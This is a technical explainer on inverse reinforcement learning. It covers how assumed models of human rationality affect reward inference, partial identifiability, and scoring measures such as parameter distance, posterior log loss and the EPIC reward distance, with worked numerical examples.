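# Measuring how well different models of human rationality recover a person's reward function

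## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the comparison needs a known answer

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to write down, and biologists have used it to study how animals behave. People forget things, grow impatient and misjudge risks, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Inferring a person's goals therefore requires an assumption about how people turn goals into choices, and researchers have proposed many. Predictive accuracy alone is not enough to pick the right one, because two assumptions can predict exactly the same choices yet imply different goals.

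### The decision problem

Most of this work describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone acting repeatedly in a partly random world. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives it six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

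The reward function gives a number to each step and so states what the agent is trying to achieve. For someone cycling home, the states could be street corners, the actions the turns available at each one, and the reward a small loss for every minute on the road plus a large gain on reaching the door. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor $\gamma$:

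$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about a thousandth when $\gamma = 0.5$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes discounting, which works if the process ends after a few steps. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

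Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function given a policy, or a sample of the behaviour it produces, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for a good policy.

### Human models

A human model is a rule that gives the probability of each behaviour for a given reward function. Skalse and Abate call it a behavioural model. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call it a planner and write it as a function $d$. The person's policy is then $\pi = d(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of numbers that specifies the reward function.

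The simplest human model is plain optimality: the person always takes a best action. Taken literally it is brittle. A single slip has probability zero under every reward function that makes it a slip, so the only reward functions left standing are ones under which the slip was a good idea. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, also called noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

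$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality constant. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the choices approach optimality. Only differences in value affect the probabilities. With two options the formula reduces to the logistic curve, so if one option is better by $\Delta$, the person picks it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. At $\beta = 1$, this probability is 73% for $\Delta = 1$ and 95% for $\Delta = 3$.

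Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the Boltzmann formula to many kinds of human feedback. They treat each kind as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some robot behaviour: comparing two trajectories, pushing a robot's arm aside, or switching the robot off (where the other option was to leave it running). They also give a reason for the exponential form. If all we know about a person is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes nothing further, in the sense of having maximum entropy. A wider margin means a smaller $\beta$.

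According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms in the field assume optimality, Boltzmann rationality or the closely related maximum causal entropy model. This last model adds a bonus for keeping one's actions random and leads to a formula of the same form as Boltzmann rationality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still uses the maximum causal entropy model as its standard baseline, and the analyst fixes a rationality constant for each demonstrator before fitting the reward.

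The Boltzmann model makes errors rarer the more reward they lose, but it cannot represent a person who errs the same way every time. Chan and colleagues model such people by altering one part of the optimal calculation at a time: a lower discount factor for someone short-sighted, distorted transition probabilities for someone who overrates their control over chance, and a distorted reward scale for someone who hates losses. Other work starts from a mechanism, as when *More Than Irrational* (2025) derives irrational-looking behaviour from imperfect memory. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's judgements, retains the rationality constant but criticises earlier methods for tying it to the overall scenario and ignoring the particular response being judged.

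### Fitting a reward

Given a human model and some behaviour, there are two common ways to infer the reward. The first is maximum likelihood. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, write it as a search for the parameters that make the observed actions least surprising:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log \tilde\pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta)$$

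Here $\tilde\pi$ is the human model and the pairs $(s_t, a_t)$ are the states and actions in the data. The algorithm tries a value of $\theta$, solves the decision problem for it, converts the resulting values into action probabilities, computes how probable the observed actions are, and adjusts $\theta$.

The alternative is Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior probability for every candidate reward, multiplies each by the probability of the observed behaviour $D$ under that candidate, and rescales so that the total is one:

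$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(D \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The result is a distribution over rewards, called the posterior, which shows how uncertain the inference is. This is useful because several rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is why *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". But the sum over candidate rewards is often too large to compute, as Jeon and colleagues point out, so many algorithms find only the most likely reward.

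Both formulas use the human model as the probability of the behaviour given the reward, so changing the model can change which reward the same behaviour supports. The generating model is the process that produced the behaviour, and the assumed model is the human model used to infer the reward. Inference is matched when the two are the same and crossed when they differ, and any difference between them is called misspecification.

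### A delayed reward

A small example shows what misspecification does. A person repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of $\theta$ two steps later. An observer knows about the 1 and wants to infer $\theta$. By the true standard, delay does not matter: a reward two steps away is worth its full $\theta$. The person, however, halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, and so sees the later option as worth only $\theta/4$. Choices follow the logistic rule with a rationality constant of 1:

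$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1-\theta/4}}$$

The observer assumes the same logistic rule and the same constant but no discounting, so the assumed model has $\theta$ where the generating model has $\theta/4$. The observer watches enough choices that the frequencies match the probabilities.

In case A, $\theta$ is 2. The person values the later reward at 0.5, which is 0.5 less than the immediate reward, and waits with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or 38%. The maximum likelihood estimate is the $\theta$ at which the assumed model also gives 38%. That requires $1 - \theta = 0.5$, so the observer infers that $\theta$ is 0.5. In case B, $\theta$ is 6. The person values the later reward at 1.5 and waits with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or 62%, so the observer infers that $\theta$ is 1.5.

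| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| True $\theta$ | 2 | 6 |
| Value the person sees, $\theta/4$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| How often the person waits | 38% | 62% |
| $\theta$ inferred without discounting | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both human models fit these frequencies exactly. In case A, a person who halves values and stands to gain 2 waits just as often as a person who does not discount and stands to gain 0.5. More data will not separate them, since more data only fixes the 38% more precisely. Nor would Bayes' rule help an observer who assumes no discounting: with enough choices the posterior piles up at 0.5, unless the prior had ruled that value out. And the two models are only two points on a line. If $p$ is the frequency of waiting, then for any discount factor $\gamma$ the reward

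$$\theta = \frac{1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\gamma^2}$$

reproduces it. In case A, a discount factor of 0.7 calls for a $\theta$ of about 1.02, and that fits perfectly too.

### What behaviour leaves open

Economists have met this problem in models of choice over time. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove a general form of it in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any discount parameters, once the reward of one reference option is set to zero, exactly one set of rewards for the other options reproduces every choice frequency in the data. The proof works backwards from the last period, where there is no future value and the choice frequencies give the rewards directly. One period earlier, the frequencies reflect current reward plus discounted future value. The future value has already been calculated, so subtracting it leaves the current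 reward. A different discount factor changes the amount subtracted, and the inferred current reward changes to compensate.

Richer behaviour can distinguish the two models. Suppose the person in case A also faces the same choice with the later reward only one step away. Someone who halves values at each step now sees 2 as worth 1, the same as the immediate reward, and waits 50% of the time. Someone who does not discount, and for whom the later reward is worth 0.5, still waits 38% of the time. The frequencies at the two delays together determine both unknowns, provided that $\theta$ is the same at both. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study this kind of evidence, in which expected future rewards change while current ones do not. It usually narrows the discount factor to a finite list of candidates (leaving aside values near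 one), though not always to a single one. Without it, they note, researchers tend to fix the factor at some plausible value such as 0.95. The later paper warns that when people also favour the present beyond ordinary discounting, the data may determine the two effects in principle, but samples of realistic size give a precise estimate only of their product.

Even if the extra delays show that the person halves values at each step, there are two possible explanations. The person may be impatient, in which case someone helping them would serve them better by ignoring the impatience and counting the later reward in full. Or the person may care less about later rewards, in which case the halving is part of their goal and needs no correction. Both explanations predict the same choices at every delay, so only the "true standard" stipulated in the example determines which is correct.

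Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone cannot determine a person's reward function, however much of it there is. Even an observer who knows the environment and the person's policy completely cannot split the policy uniquely into a reward and a planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner outputs the policy regardless of the reward, which proves the claim.

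Preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrivances, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that a person wants exactly whatever they do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of its reward. This part of the argument is looser than the theorem because it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable, and they admit that nobody has settled that. The same problem arises with ordinary explanations, such as impatience and a real indifference to the future. Choosing between them takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which the observer has to supply because it cannot be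 inferred from the behaviour.

### The four parts of a recovery study

A researcher who wants to know which human model leads to the correct reward therefore needs to know the true reward in advance. In a recovery study, the researcher fixes the true reward, obtains behaviour based on it, gives the inference algorithm only that behaviour, and then measures the recovery error, which is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Designing such a study involves four decisions.

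- **Who produces the behaviour.** This can be a simulated agent whose biases the experimenter writes down, or real people.
- **Where the true reward comes from.** In a simulation the experimenter sets it. With real people, whose own rewards nobody can observe, the experimenter has to teach them one.
- **How inference runs.** This covers the assumed model, the choice between likelihood and Bayes, the amount of data, and what the algorithm knows about the environment.
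- **How to score the result.** The candidates include distances between rewards and measures of how well someone would do by acting on the inferred one.

In Chan and colleagues' main experiment, simulated people with various biases act in 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 2 actions. The true reward is a set of three numbers with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidates. With so few candidates, the researchers could apply Bayes' rule exactly, which they did to separate failures of the algorithm from difficulties that come from the person. The score is the negative logarithm of the posterior probability on the true reward, averaged over many runs.

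Hong and colleagues made almost all of these choices differently. In their grid-world experiments, the unknown was a single number, the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated person was short-sighted or had false beliefs about how the world works, while the assumed model was always noisily rational. They inferred the parameter by maximum likelihood and scored the result by the squared difference between the inferred and true values. They also calculated exactly how often the simulated person would visit each state, which removes sampling error. In a further experiment, on a game about landing a spacecraft, they trained a policy to imitate the pooled play of ten people and inferred the reward from its behaviour. They took the position of the landing pad as the true reward, which is a known answer only if the ten players were trying to land there.

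These two studies differ in so many ways that their errors can't be compared directly. Even the delayed-reward example, which has a simulated person, a stipulated reward and a simple inference, still lacks the fourth part, a score. The choice of score determines whether inferring 0.5 when the true value is 2 counts as a smaller or larger error than inferring 1.5 when the true value is 6.

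## Errors in reward parameters, and when two rewards count as the same

If the score is the size of the error, the observer did better in case A, where the estimate is off by 1.5, than in case B, where it is off by 4.5. But in case A the observer wrongly concludes that the immediate reward is better. In case B the observer underrates the later reward by more but still correctly concludes that it is worth waiting for.

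### Distance and direction

Write each reward function as a pair of numbers, (immediate, delayed). In case A the truth is (1, 2) and the estimate is (1, 0.5). In case B the truth is (1, 6) and the estimate is (1, 1.5). Squared parameter distance adds up the squared differences between the estimate $\hat\theta$ and the truth $\theta^*$:

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2=\sum_i(\hat\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2$$

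This gives 2.25 for case A and 20.25 for case B, the squares of 1.5 and 4.5. An experimenter can compute this score only if they know the true parameters and the inferred reward uses the same parameters in the same units. The score doesn't measure how an error affects decisions. An observer who estimated the later reward in case A at 3.5 would get the ranking right but score as badly as one who estimated it at 0.5.

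Cosine similarity also needs the true parameters, but it ignores the length of the two vectors and compares only their directions:

$$\cos(\hat\theta,\theta^*)=\frac{\sum_i\hat\theta_i\,\theta^*_i}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two reward vectors point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways. It is 0.80 in case A and 0.91 in case B, so it gives the higher score to the estimate with the correct ranking. That is partly luck, because the cosine depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every reward in case A makes the truth (11, 12) and the estimate (11, 10.5). This changes nothing for someone who must take one option or the other, and the estimate still has the ranking backwards, but the cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.998.

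A middling cosine can also go with perfect behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes a method in which people use a slider to show how much they prefer one robot trajectory to another. In simulated driving with ten reward parameters, the best way of choosing questions reached an average cosine of only 0.86 after 20 questions, yet the learned rewards led to driving that collected all the reward available. A motion planner often picks the same trajectory for a range of parameters, so an error in direction may not affect the driving. In Chan and colleagues' driving experiment, the two measures ranked the estimates differently. Estimates from a driver who planned three steps ahead had a cosine of 0.999 and earned 0.939 of the normalised return, while those from a driver who planned five steps ahead had a cosine of 0.940 and earned 0.981. The experiment used only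 four reward settings, so this difference is weak evidence. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the measures common in human-robot interaction and similarly found, from a worst-case analysis, that both of the main classes can fail to show how good the learned behaviour is.

### Posterior log loss

Distance and cosine both score a single estimate. Posterior log loss, the score in Chan and colleagues' main experiment, comes from the posterior instead:

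$$\text{log loss}=-\log P(\theta^*\mid D)$$

The score is zero if the posterior puts probability 1 on the truth, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

The natural baseline for log loss is the entropy of the prior, $H(\theta)=-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log P(\theta)$, which is the average log loss of an algorithm that ignores the behaviour and keeps the prior. With four equally likely candidates, the baseline is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. An algorithm with a lower average loss has extracted some information about the reward from the behaviour, while one with a higher average loss would have done better by keeping the prior.

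Suppose the observer in case A considers four values for the later reward (0.5, 1.5, 2 and 6) and initially gives each a probability of 25%. The person waits 3 times out of 8, and later 30 times out of 80.

| Log loss in case A | After 8 choices | After 80 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Observer assumes no discounting | 2.60 | 22.1 |
| Observer assumes the correct discounting | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Observer ignores the choices | 1.39 | 1.39 |

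Under the wrong model, log loss rises with more data because the posterior grows more confident in 0.5, whereas squared distance would settle at 2.25. In case B, an observer who assumes no discounting already has a log loss of 10.5 after seeing the person wait five times out of eight. Without discounting, a person who stood to gain 6 by waiting would wait more than 99% of the time, so three refusals make the true reward look almost impossible. Log loss and parameter distance therefore both rank case B as the worse failure, while cosine similarity does not.

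When inference is matched, as Chan and colleagues point out, the average log loss equals the entropy of the prior minus the information that the behaviour carries about the reward. When inference is crossed, there is an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(\theta^*\mid D)\big]=H(\theta\mid D)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid D)\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the posterior under the generating model, $q$ is the posterior under the assumed model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. So if the true rewards come from the prior and the computation is exact, no assumed model can beat the generating model on average. Finding in a simulation that matched inference does better than crossed inference therefore only confirms an identity. The size of the gap is informative, and so is a crossed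 log loss above that of the prior, which Chan and colleagues observed.

Log loss needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the true one. If the reward parameters are continuous, it uses a probability density, so its value depends on the parameters' units. It also treats all wrong candidates alike, so probability placed on a reward almost identical to the true one raises the loss as much as the same probability placed on the opposite of the true one.

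Researchers sometimes report a different log score, the likelihood of held-out answers. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* uses it in a study with real users because it doesn't require knowing the true reward. For the same reason, it can't measure recovery. In the delayed-reward example, both human models would get the same score.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

These recovery scores compare the inferred reward with one true reward, though many others may serve just as well. Two reward functions are equivalent with respect to some object, such as the set of optimal policies, if both produce the same object. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and so preserves the ranking of policies. In a task that never ends, with discount factor $\gamma$, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$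 to every return, which also preserves the ranking.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to each step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Suppose someone cycling home earns an extra point for every block closer to home and loses one for every block further away, with no discounting. A rider who starts five blocks away collects five extra points by any route, because points lost on a detour are regained on the way back. The shaped reward can therefore have very different values from the original while the same route remains optimal under both.

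Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each kind of data fails to detect. When several rewards fit even unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable. Their main results, for a known environment and discount factor, include these:

| Unlimited data from | Changes to the reward that stay undetected |
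|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy with known $\beta$ | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average |
| Noisy (Boltzmann) comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with known $\beta$ | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Positive scaling and changes to impossible steps, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of the rewards |

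Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how close two options are in reward, whereas the choices of a person who never errs show only their order.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most kinds of data when the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) applies the idea to data collection, with an algorithm that chooses questions to distinguish only between rewards that rank trajectories differently.

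Two rewards that are equivalent in one environment can differ in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 2 for the two places have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1, so both give the same Boltzmann-rational policy. If the first place becomes 90% likely, the averages become 0.2 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the dynamics differ, the learned reward can imply any values for the affected actions, provided that rewards can vary with the state a step leads to.

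For a recovery study, these theorems identify errors that should not count against a human model, because inference with the correct model and unlimited data would still make them. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems don't cover misspecification, because they assume that the data come from the process the algorithm supposes. Even with a correct model, the remaining ambiguity can be harmful. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate study agents such as hyperbolic discounters, who discount steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. The behaviour of such agents generally doesn't determine even the correct optimal policy.

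### Scale and the rationality constant

The Boltzmann entries in the table assume a known $\beta$, which nobody has for a real person. Optimal values are sums of rewards, so multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies every $Q^*$ by $c$, and dividing $\beta$ by $c$ restores the original choice probabilities:

$$\frac{\beta}{c}\,Q^*_{cR}(s,a)=\beta\,Q^*_R(s,a)$$

Behaviour determines only the product of the rewards and the rationality constant $\beta$. Someone with rewards (1, 2) and a $\beta$ of 1 acts exactly like someone with rewards (10, 20) and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The squared distance between those two reward vectors is 405, but their cosine similarity is 1. The delayed-reward example avoided this problem only because the observer knew both $\beta$ and the size of the immediate reward.

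The usual remedy is to fix the constant $\beta$. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) mostly leaves it at 1 and notes that scaling the reward has the same effect. This convention is reasonable, but it then determines the size of the inferred reward. If one laboratory fixes $\beta$ at 1 and another fixes it at 10, the rewards they infer from the same data will differ tenfold, and the laboratory whose choice happens to match the experimenter's units will report the smaller parameter error.

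Simulations with a fixed $\beta$ have a related problem. In a grid world, Chan and colleagues found that a Boltzmann-rational agent with rewards of (4, 4) acted more like an optimal agent than one with rewards of (1, 1), because larger rewards make larger differences in value. An algorithm given $\beta$ can therefore infer the size of the reward from how consistently the agent chooses, which improves its log loss. But a real person may choose consistently because they care a lot or because they are careful.

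Other human models may not confound reward scale with $\beta$. Chan and colleagues' loss-averse agent passes each reward through a logarithm before planning, so doubling all the rewards changes the balance between large and small ones, and no change in $\beta$ undoes that. The raw parameter errors of this model and the Boltzmann model are therefore not directly comparable, because the reward scale can be inferred from behaviour in the first but is chosen by the analyst in the second. A fair comparison first puts all the rewards on a common scale, or uses a score that ignores scale, such as cosine similarity or the reward distances EPIC and STARC.

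### A constant shift that reverses the best policy

Constant shifts look as harmless as scaling, but Knox and colleagues found a common case in which they are not. In their setting, people compare pairs of segments, which are short stretches of behaviour of equal length. The usual assumption is the partial-return model, in which the reward collected within each segment determines the preference:

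$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\sigma_1)-G(\sigma_2))}}$$

Adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $cn$ to the undiscounted return of every segment of length $n$. The difference between two such segments stays the same, so no number of preferences between them can determine $c$. This doesn't matter if every trajectory has the same length, but it can matter if the agent affects when the task ends. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, where the task ends, does best by reaching the goal quickly. If 2 is added to the reward at every step, each step earns 1 point and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

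Parameter scores can almost entirely miss an error that changes which behaviour is best. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, an ordinary step on a plain road gives a reward of −1, reaching the destination gives 50, and running into a sheep gives −50. Either of the last two events ends the task. Adding 2 to each reward changes the vector from (−1, 50, −50) to (1, 52, −48). The squared distance is 12, which is small for vectors about 71 long, and the cosine similarity is 0.999. Yet the best behaviour changes from driving to the destination to driving around indefinitely. Log loss does reflect that the data cannot distinguish the two rewards. If both are equally likely at the start, the true one can never get more than half the probability, so the loss stays at or above 0.69. But the same minimum would apply if the difference between the two rewards had no practical effect.

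A constant shift is safe in an endless discounted task because it is potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ in every state. It is not safe in a task that ends. There, $\Phi$ must be zero at the end, so shaping includes a correction on the final step that a constant shift lacks.

This is consistent with the table, where noisy comparisons determine the reward completely, because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between stretches of different lengths, including a single step against nothing at all. Those comparisons show whether a step is worth taking, which comparisons between stretches of equal length cannot show.

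Knox and colleagues instead propose the regret preference model, in which people prefer the segment that departs less from optimal decisions. A shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes these preferences. They prove that unlimited preferences of this kind, covering all pairs of segments, identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The theorem assumes that the model generates the preferences, and doesn't show that people judge this way. In tasks that could end early, they found that the partial-return model performed catastrophically with both simulated and human preferences unless they added a fix for the shift. Without such a fix, a difference between the two models' results in those tasks could come from the undetermined constant rather than from how well each model describes people.

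### Choosing one reward or keeping the whole set

One response to partial identifiability is to choose a single reward by an explicit rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this for the maximum causal entropy model. It starts from the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which always fits the person's behaviour and is higher for actions they are more likely to take. The other rewards that fit are shaped versions of this one. A normalisation, such as giving one reference action a reward of zero in every state, then selects exactly one reward. The method finds it by estimating the policy and solving a linear equation for the values.

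The normalisation makes no difference when comparing two policies in the same environment with the same discount factor, and any reward that fits will do. It matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward values. If the person does not follow the maximum causal entropy model, the method still returns a unique reward, but it may not be the person's own. A recovery study has to normalise the true reward in the same way, or the parameter error will include the difference between the two normalisations.

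The alternative is to keep every reward that fits the observed behaviour, which researchers call the feasible reward set. A set is harder to score than a single estimate because the score has to reflect both whether the set contains the true reward and how small the set is. Otherwise, a set containing every possible reward could score well, as could a small set that excludes the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how useful the set of rewards that fit the data is for a stated purpose. They calculate each possible output's worst loss over all the rewards in the set, then choose the output with the smallest worst loss. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the purpose. In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of item at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the task is to estimate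 how much she prefers one policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate based on an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The robust estimate is quite close to the true answer, but the range includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers.

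If the goal is to output a reward, the same rule selects the centre of the smallest ball containing the set, and this centre can lie outside the set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the set's average instead.

The worst-case guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and a misspecified human model may exclude it. In case A, an observer who knows the exact choice frequencies but assumes no discounting gets a feasible set containing only 0.5. The set's uninformativeness is zero, but the true value is 2. A comparison of human models therefore has to check that each set contains the known true reward before counting its small size as an advantage.

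*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* relies on a similar condition. Its method takes several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how much reward they lose, and keeps the rewards under which all of them stay within their limits. The rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, which removes the ambiguity of scale. The score is the most that the truly optimal policy could lose, compared with the best policy, under any reward in the set. A low score shows that the truly optimal policy does well under the inferred rewards, but other policies that do well under them may still be bad under the true reward. For example, a reward that is the same for every state and action makes all policies equally good, so a set containing only that reward would get a perfect score of zero. Such a reward also fits any demonstrators, and the paper treats degenerate rewards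 of this kind as a problem that needs further constraints.

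## Distances between reward functions: EPIC, STARC and their relatives

Parameter scores penalise an inferred reward for differences that have no effect on which policy is best. A reward distance removes these differences and measures what remains. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced one such distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They believed it was the first method of scoring a learned reward without training a policy on it.

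Until then, researchers had usually trained an agent on the learned reward and measured how much true reward it collected. This test can mislead because an agent may do badly when its training failed, even if the learned reward is correct, and it can do well with a wrong reward. Suppose a person prefers A to B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so the error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C, the person's least favourite.

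### How EPIC works

EPIC first rewrites each reward in a canonical form, which is identical for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The experimenter chooses a distribution over states and another over actions (uniform ones are the simplest) and calculates, for every step,

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets are independent random draws from those distributions. So the formula takes the reward for the step, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts both the average reward for leaving $s$ and the discounted average reward over all steps.

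A small example has two states, $x$ and $y$, one action and a discount factor of 0.5. The reward is zero everywhere until it is shaped with a potential of 0 at $x$ and 4 at $y$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ then gives 2, moving back gives −4, staying at $y$ gives −2 and staying at $x$ gives 0. The average reward is 1 for steps that start at $x$, −3 for steps that start at $y$ and −1 overall. The canonical value of the step from $x$ to $y$ is therefore $2+0.5(-3)-1-0.5(-1)=0$. The canonical values of the other three steps are also zero, the same as the original reward.

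The cancellation works for any potential. Raising the potential at $s$ lowers the reward for every step out of $s$, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average. The averages run over steps from every state to every other state, including steps the environment doesn't allow. Gleave and colleagues intended this, because a step that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another.

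EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards using their Pearson correlation $\rho$ over a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each step gets:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Constant shifts and positive scaling don't change the correlation, so with both stages applied, the distance doesn't depend on shifts, scaling or shaping.

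EPIC also obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This is useful when the experimenter knows the true reward only approximately. If the approximation is within 0.05 of the true reward, any score measured against it is within 0.05 of the score measured against the true reward. Two human models whose scores differ by less than 0.10 could therefore be ranked in the wrong order.

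### The delayed reward again

The delayed-reward example illustrates the correlation stage. If each outcome is a one-step choice that ends the episode, shaping shifts every reward by the same constant, which the correlation removes. In case A, the correlation between the true rewards (1, 2) and the inferred rewards (1, 0.5) is −1, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. In case B, the correlation between (1, 6) and (1, 1.5) is 1, so the distance is 0.

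When there are only two outcomes, equally weighted, and each reward function gives them unequal rewards, the distance is always 0 or 1, because the two functions are either perfectly correlated or perfectly negatively correlated. The distance then depends only on whether the observer ranks the outcomes correctly. In case A, an estimate of 0.99 would score 1 and an estimate of 1.01 would score 0.

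If there is also an immediate reward of 3, which the observer knows about, the true rewards in case B become (1, 3, 6) and the inferred ones become (1, 3, 1.5), so the correlation between them falls from 1 to 0.13.

| Outcomes compared, with equal weight | Distance in case A | Distance in case B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate 1 and the later reward | 1 | 0 |
| Immediate 1, immediate 3 and the later reward | 0.35 | 0.66 |

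Adding one outcome, whose value the observer has exactly right, reverses which estimate looks worse. The reversal makes sense if all three options are available. In case A, the option worth 3 is best under both the true and the inferred reward, so the error only affects the order of the two inferior options. In case B, the observer would choose the option worth 3 over the one worth 6.

The weights matter as much as the list of outcomes. In every row of the next table, the true rewards are (1, 3, 6) and the inferred rewards are (1, 3, 1.5).

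| Weight on immediate 1, immediate 3 and the later reward | Distance in case B |
|---|---|
| 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 0.31 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 0.57 |
| Equal | 0.66 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0.85 |

An experimenter who gave the immediate 3 a weight of 1% would report a fairly small error, even though an observer with all three options would still choose wrongly. Experimenters comparing human models therefore need to use the same outcomes and weights for every model, and should fix them before seeing any scores.

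### Predicting returns in an unseen maze

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards in a small grid. It gave a distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it that looked quite different, and 0.27 between two rewards that have the same best route if every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, the best routes differ, because under one of the rewards it is worth losing 1 point on a detour to avoid losing 4 in a drop. An experimenter who only watched agents in the grid without slipping could have thought those two rewards were equivalent.

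A simpler method, which correlates episode returns, did worse than EPIC. In a task where an agent moves along a line, it gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and its shaped equivalent, because the shaping added a different amount for each random starting position. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001.

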